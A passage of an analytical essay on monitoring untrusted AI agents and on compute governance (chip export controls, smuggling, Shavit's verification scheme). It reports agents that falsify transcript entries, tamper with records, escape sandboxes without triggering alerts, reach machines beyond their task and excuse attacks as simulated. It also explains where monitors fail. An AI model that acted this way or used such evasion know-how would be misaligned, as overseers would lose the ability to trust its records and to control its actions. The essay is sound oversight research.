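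An alert in the first half of that hour might have prevented the disclosure, but no response could have done so once the submission was public. Monitoring that takes half an hour is therefore useful against an agent that has to search for a way out, but nearly useless against one that already knows the way or has permission to send messages. Only a gate or a blocking monitor helps against the second kind of agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted a similar arrangement after its own incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran before it resumed the riskiest ones.

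### Replaying old failures

OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model after this and other failures. In one of them, the model got past a scanner through several steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session to ask the user to look. To test it, staff replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

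That result is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much so because OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions, the recall or the false-positive rate. It does acknowledge that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replayed sessions were also the ones that had inspired the safeguards. Some of the improvement could be luck, since the model may not attempt the same action in a replay.

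In one of the missed incidents, the model connected to its user's other live machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines, all for no good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. Both incidents were minor because of how they turned out, but a defender who wants early warning would want to know about them, much as OpenAI would have benefited from taking the June 27 scanning alert more seriously.

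### What a synthetic attack measures

Developers mostly test offline monitors with synthetic attacks. These tests measure a monitor's recall on attacks the testers thought of. They can't measure the false-positive rate, which mattered far more than recall in the example above, because every test transcript is harmful.

GovAI wants developers to report both the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a filter passes 40% of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. The system then catches about 29% of attacks (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8), but the developer could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90%.

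A test of one component is easy to mistake for a test of the whole system. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April, to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system and not the full system.

GovAI also asks for synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. This is its hardest request to meet, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by a strategic model to compare them with. Transcripts from July would be a start, but the agents in them discussed their plans openly. GovAI's list could usefully also include the number of flags that reach people each week and the number that people read, because without these figures an outsider can't tell whether a team is in the first row of the table or the last.

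### Whether the records are true

All of this assumes that the transcript describes what the agent did. For July, OpenAI stated that the tampering it observed did not affect its monitors' logs, but this is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries Wijk and colleagues found in roughly 7% of their transcripts.

Both accounts could be right if they mean different things. A log that nobody altered after it was written can still contain a false statement from inside the sandbox. OpenAI may have meant that its logs were unaltered, or that its monitors rely on a different record from the one the investigators read. Neither document settles this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

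Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale falsification, and by July 13 the agents had not found a way to change entries already in the record. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering, but they seemed uninterested in changing their chains of thought, where many of them described the plan. A monitor that read the chains of thought would have caught these agents easily.

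A more careful agent would falsify only the entry that recorded the harmful act. If falsification hid the act in a random 7% of harmful sessions, a recall of 90% would fall only to about 84%. But an agent has the most reason to falsify entries in harmful sessions, so the share could be far higher than 7%.

Here a second set of records helps a great deal. If the host keeps its own list of commands out of the agent's reach, a program can compare it with the transcript and raise an alarm when they disagree. Honest agents should rarely cause a mismatch, so this check would add few false alarms to the queue. Falsifying the transcript would then make the agent easier to catch. Extra copies of the transcript would not help, because they would all contain the same false entry.

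### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it. The important figure is the difference between this rate and the rate in real use, because if the model raised the possibility just as often there, its suspicion would not help it tell the two apart.

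Anthropic's own audits found a lower rate using a stricter measure. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offers little estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

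A model that behaves well when it suspects a test will make developers too confident, but a model can also use that suspicion to excuse bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept the excuse, so it should judge the action even when the agent describes the situation as a simulation.

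Reasoning text is becoming less informative in other ways. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this unprompted.

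AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes under a monitor that read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. It refused 64% of all its runs, so if it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that a well-built sandbox also makes escapes easier to detect, because an agent has to do more that looks suspicious.

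Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company that keeps the same records and monitor should therefore expect its recall to fall with each new generation of models, even though its coverage figures stay the same.

### Reading internal activity

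If a model writes down less of its thinking, a monitor can try to read the thinking directly from the model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months, including such monitors.

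One method translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a set of internal numbers into a short description, and the second learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this.

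These readings come from the model service, so code inside a sandbox can't fake them, but they are hard to check. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true as a person would understand them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies by other methods, but a production monitor would have to be right about thoughts that nobody has confirmed.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are therefore suitable for the first stage, where a false flag uses up only some of an investigator's computing time, but would be a poor basis for deciding that an agent is innocent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions more generally that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

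### An experiment with equal budgets

No developer has published a comparison of broad and narrow records in which both sides had the same resources. Such a comparison would be fairly simple to run. An outside team would plant harmful sessions in a developer's ordinary traffic, using dummy keys and files, at a realistic rate such as 10 in 100,000. Two review teams would then look for the planted sessions, one with only the records from the model service and the network boundary, and the other with all records, including host, account and repository records joined by task. Each team would have the same budget to divide between monitors and reviewers, and neither would know how many sessions were planted or when.

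The comparison should measure the share of planted attacks that a person escalates before the harm is complete. Counting attacks that a monitor flags at any point would favour the team with more records, even if no one read them. The comparison should also include false alarms and the delay before each escalation, since a team could find every attack by stopping everyone's work.

Live agents should carry out the attacks, because prewritten transcripts can't show how a model acts when it suspects a test. The attacks should range in length from seconds to days. Some should leave false entries in the transcript, and a few should be of a kind new to the developer. The developer could expect the broad records to work better against slow attacks and false entries. Both teams would probably fail on attacks that take seconds, and the developer would have to spend its money on gates.

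Each team would need about 93 planted attacks to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If both teams received the same attacks at ten a week, the experiment would take just over nine weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The independent evaluators who are gaining inside access to Anthropic could plant the attacks and publish the two detection rates as part of that measure.

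## The same choice in compute governance

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI development face much the same choice as a company with untrusted agents. They can control a few points through which computing hardware must pass, or they can check what people do with the hardware they already have. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments look to hardware. Building an advanced model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute), but anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can easily share it. The US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict a single encryption algorithm.

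Compute is easier to govern for four reasons. It is detectable, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. And very few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them.

But detecting a data centre does not reveal what it computes. Sastry and colleagues point out that outsiders would need reports from the owner to learn which models run there, and that the same building usually handles much unrelated work. They think governments have to watch development as well as use, because one copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips and is very hard to find.

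### Four gates in the supply chain

The first chokepoint is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, and these machines took decades to develop. A country without them can try to use older machines, but some analysts expect this to be much less efficient.

At the next stage, fabrication, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips in the most advanced size classes in 2020. China gets around this chokepoint by making its own chips, but so far it makes few. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States.

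The third gate is export. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the importer must vet its own customers and keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely, so after the sale the seller depends on the importer's monitoring.

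Cloud access is the last chokepoint. A developer that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal for Chinese firms if the chip's owner was not Chinese.

### What goes round the export gate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as several. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

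Other estimates cover different periods and use different units. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100s at the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems. Smuggling on this scale goes far beyond a few isolated lapses, but the range of estimates is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

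Rented chips come on top of this. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total, including chips rented from Western clouds. The first, based on counting chips, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and the second, based on the computing jobs Chinese firms run, is 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

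Much of the evidence comes from comparing records that different people keep for different purposes, as a company might compare its log store with its billing system. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, where China's figure is 75 times Taiwan's. That ratio is less informative than it looks because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them. Any server that passes through a third country therefore widens the gap, including unrestricted servers.

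Electricity demand provides another check. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. The servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Counting the chips directly has proved hard. An auditor who has to be told which warehouses to visit can't know how many chips are missing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

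Public records reveal even less. For *Covert Compute* (2026), Kondi searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, bundled inside larger contracts. Kondi also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade. Sometimes the first evidence appears only after training is over. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in finished Chinese models.

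### The rule of November 19, 2026

US export rules already covered chips sent to Chinese-owned firms in any country. But guidance from May 2026, described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", so they could still rent them to Chinese customers. On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, barred much of this renting. The aim, according to BIS (2026), is to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

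Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Operators that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned buyers.

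"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 16,000, and about 750 of them reach the threshold. At full speed, those chips would take about five months to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four times what Google used for its PaLM model in 2022. A run 13 times larger would take more than five years. The rule therefore leaves room for modest projects but not frontier ones, provided that operators correctly add up the processing performance of data centres that work together, as the rule requires.

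It also immediately affected legitimate trade. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro could not deliver servers already on order. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule depends on sellers and operators knowing who their customers are. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't enforce its existing policies, or learn how firms get around them, without requiring cloud companies to identify their users. A gate on cloud access is therefore partly a monitoring system, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the customer records.

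China is building its own chokepoint, around models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) describes draft export controls that would cover deploying restricted Chinese models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A developer that serves foreign customers from its own computers keeps the weights and can cut a customer off, but it can't recall weights that have left the country, so this exception is less of a gap than it may appear.

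Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and also withdrew the H200 licences, its lead over China in available compute in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030 the lead could be from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. The export gate's value will therefore depend more and more on the two gates before it.

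### Checking use: Shavit's scheme

None of these gates can distinguish a permitted use of a chip from a forbidden one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way for a government or an international body to check that nobody has broken agreed rules on training models. (Chinchilla is a model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The rules might limit a training run's total compute, restrict its data or require approval above a certain size. The scheme has three steps, plus a directory of who owns each chip.

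The first step takes place on the chip. During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change with every update. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly pauses it and copies these weights to the owner's storage. The software also computes a hash of the copy, and either stores the hash where the owner can't change it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. The inspectors have only the hash, so they learn nothing about the model yet.

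In the second step, inspectors pick chips at random from the directory and examine them at the data centre or at a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number to make sure the owner hasn't sold or replaced the chip. They also read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. A well-equipped owner with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its protections, but most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

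In the third step, the owner has to account for each hash with a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and a series of saved weights from the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspectors choose a few short segments to repeat. For each segment, they train from one set of saved weights to the next and check whether the results nearly match. If the transcript is genuine, they can use it to check whether the run broke the rules.

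This last step is the least ready. Other researchers have produced false transcripts that passed an early version of the test, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. A cheating state would also be a tougher opponent than the test's designers assumed, since it knows the true transcript and might spend more on forging a false one than it spent on the training. The inspectors have one advantage, because the owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which checks they will run.

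### Why a sample is enough

Shavit's proposal can rely on sampling because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and finding any one of them exposes the whole run. Suppose a country has a million chips and a forbidden run uses 10,000 of them for a month. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, inspecting 242 random chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run. If the forbidden work needed only one chip, inspectors would have to examine about 947,000 for the same chance. A company trying to catch an agent that sends out one key has the same problem, so it can't rely on samples.

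The table gives Shavit's figures for a world with ten million H100s and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. This guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because early records from a forbidden run look like those from a permitted one. The last column compares the chips needed with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | H100s needed to do this in a year | Chips to inspect per year | Chips needed, as a share of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents |
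|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM) | 82 | 299,000 | 0.01% |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 77,200 | 0.05% |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 6,020 | 0.6% |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | 58 | 62% |

Shavit calculates that 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could enforce a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations worldwide. The calculation allows for chips three times as fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

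That small number would grow quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's stock grew at the same rate and the limit stayed fixed, the number of inspectors would rise from 232 to about 3,600 in three years. Raising the limit would reduce that number, but better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a higher limit might miss the models it was meant to catch.

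The last column shows a more basic difficulty, which is that inspectors can sample only chips in the directory, and smuggled chips would not be in it. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. With 1% of the smuggled stock, a developer could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under three weeks without any risk of inspection. Shavit therefore wants governments to track every chip from the factory to its final owner, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspecting a sample of chips is the main alternative to monitoring a chokepoint, but it still relies on the chokepoint at the factories to compile the directory.

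### Later proposals and the objections to them

Proposals since 2023 try to avoid depending on any one mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state that had secretly altered its chips would still have to evade detection by the attached devices and keep its engineers quiet.

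*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes putting a small processor that outsiders can audit beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules, and in principle it could stop work that doesn't. The rules would then be enforced at every chip, much as a distributed firewall enforces its rules at every machine.

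Some of the parts exist. Nvidia has used signed chip software to limit cryptocurrency mining, and several large chip designers have agreed to adopt a common open-source security component. But Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or tested against serious attack, so a treaty that relied on them now would depend on unproven technology.

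One objection is that inspectors might pass a developer's training data, settings and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, to a rival. Shavit proposes running the checks on a cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner would load the real transcript there, and the inspectors would learn only the result. Building a cluster that two rival states both trust may be about as hard as any other part of the scheme.

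The other objection is sovereignty. A state that buys foreign chips with built-in monitoring has to trust that the designer left no hidden way to spy on it or switch the chips off. Open designs help because the buyer's engineers can examine them, but the engineers can't easily confirm that the delivered chip matches the design. Sastry and colleagues add that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever holds it. These objections are strongest against hardware that can stop a chip and weaker against occasional inspections, which states have accepted before. Russia, for example, let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

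Overhead also affects whether developers and states will agree to monitoring. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. OpenAI voluntarily accepts an overhead of roughly 20% to monitor its own models, but a state might refuse to sign an agreement that imposed a similar overhead for a rival's benefit.

### Where the comparison with AI control holds

Compulsory routing matters in both fields. Every advanced chip leaves one of a few factories, so a directory that starts there can be nearly complete. Lists that depend on buyers or cloud companies to report their customers are best-effort, and the Megaspeed case shows how quickly they become unreliable.

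Declaring which chips are monitored also matters. Shavit's scheme has to exempt some chips because nobody has a simple way to tell AI training from climate modelling on the same hardware. Those chips should count as unknown, like agents' unmonitored actions, especially if the state chooses which ones to exempt.

The two fields differ most in who is being watched. A company can inspect any of its own sandboxes without asking, while a government has to persuade another government or compel a firm that has lawyers and legitimate secrets. But states and firms have reputations and other things to lose. Shavit assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, so a good chance of exposure within a month may be enough to deter it. Nobody knows whether a hostile model would respond to that threat, so a company that designs for the worst case can't rely on deterrence.

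The companies that run the checkpoints also have different interests. A company that builds a sandbox wants it to contain the AI, while a chip maker earns money from the exports it screens. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known firm ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them.

Finally, one escape can defeat a sandbox, but export controls that leak still slow a rival down. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of leading AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise that to about 8%. The controls have therefore worked fairly well if the aim is to keep a large lead in compute, but they have failed if the aim is to make sure that nobody trains a particular kind of dangerous model and that model needs only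 a few thousand chips.

### What would settle the choice

The choice depends first on how many chips are unaccounted for. Governments could match the serial numbers of chips leaving the factories against those in known data centres, and publish the difference every year. To enforce a limit of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they would need to be sure that no single party could hide and use together more than about 4,000 H100s. Documented smuggling alone accounts for more than 70 times that many, although many owners probably hold those chips. A hidden stock of the present size would matter much less for a limit of 10<sup>28</sup>, because a cheat would have to gather most of it in one place and power it undetected.

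The November rule will test whether closing paths one at a time can work. If the gap between China's and Malaysia's trade figures shrinks during 2027 and no similar gap opens elsewhere, it can. If the same volume reappears through another country, governments will have more reason to fund checks on how chips are used, since they would be looking for the chips anyway.

Shavit's scheme needs a trial before anyone can rely on it. A few developers could each volunteer a data centre, and a separate team could hide forbidden runs of known size among the ordinary work and forge transcripts to conceal them. Inspectors would report how many runs they found, how many forgeries passed, how much the checks slowed training and what secrets they learned. A single government could run this trial with its own companies, without a treaty. If inspectors caught nine in ten hidden runs at an overhead near 1%,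 states would have a reason to negotiate over inspections. If forged transcripts kept passing, states would still have only export and cloud controls, both of which can be evaded.
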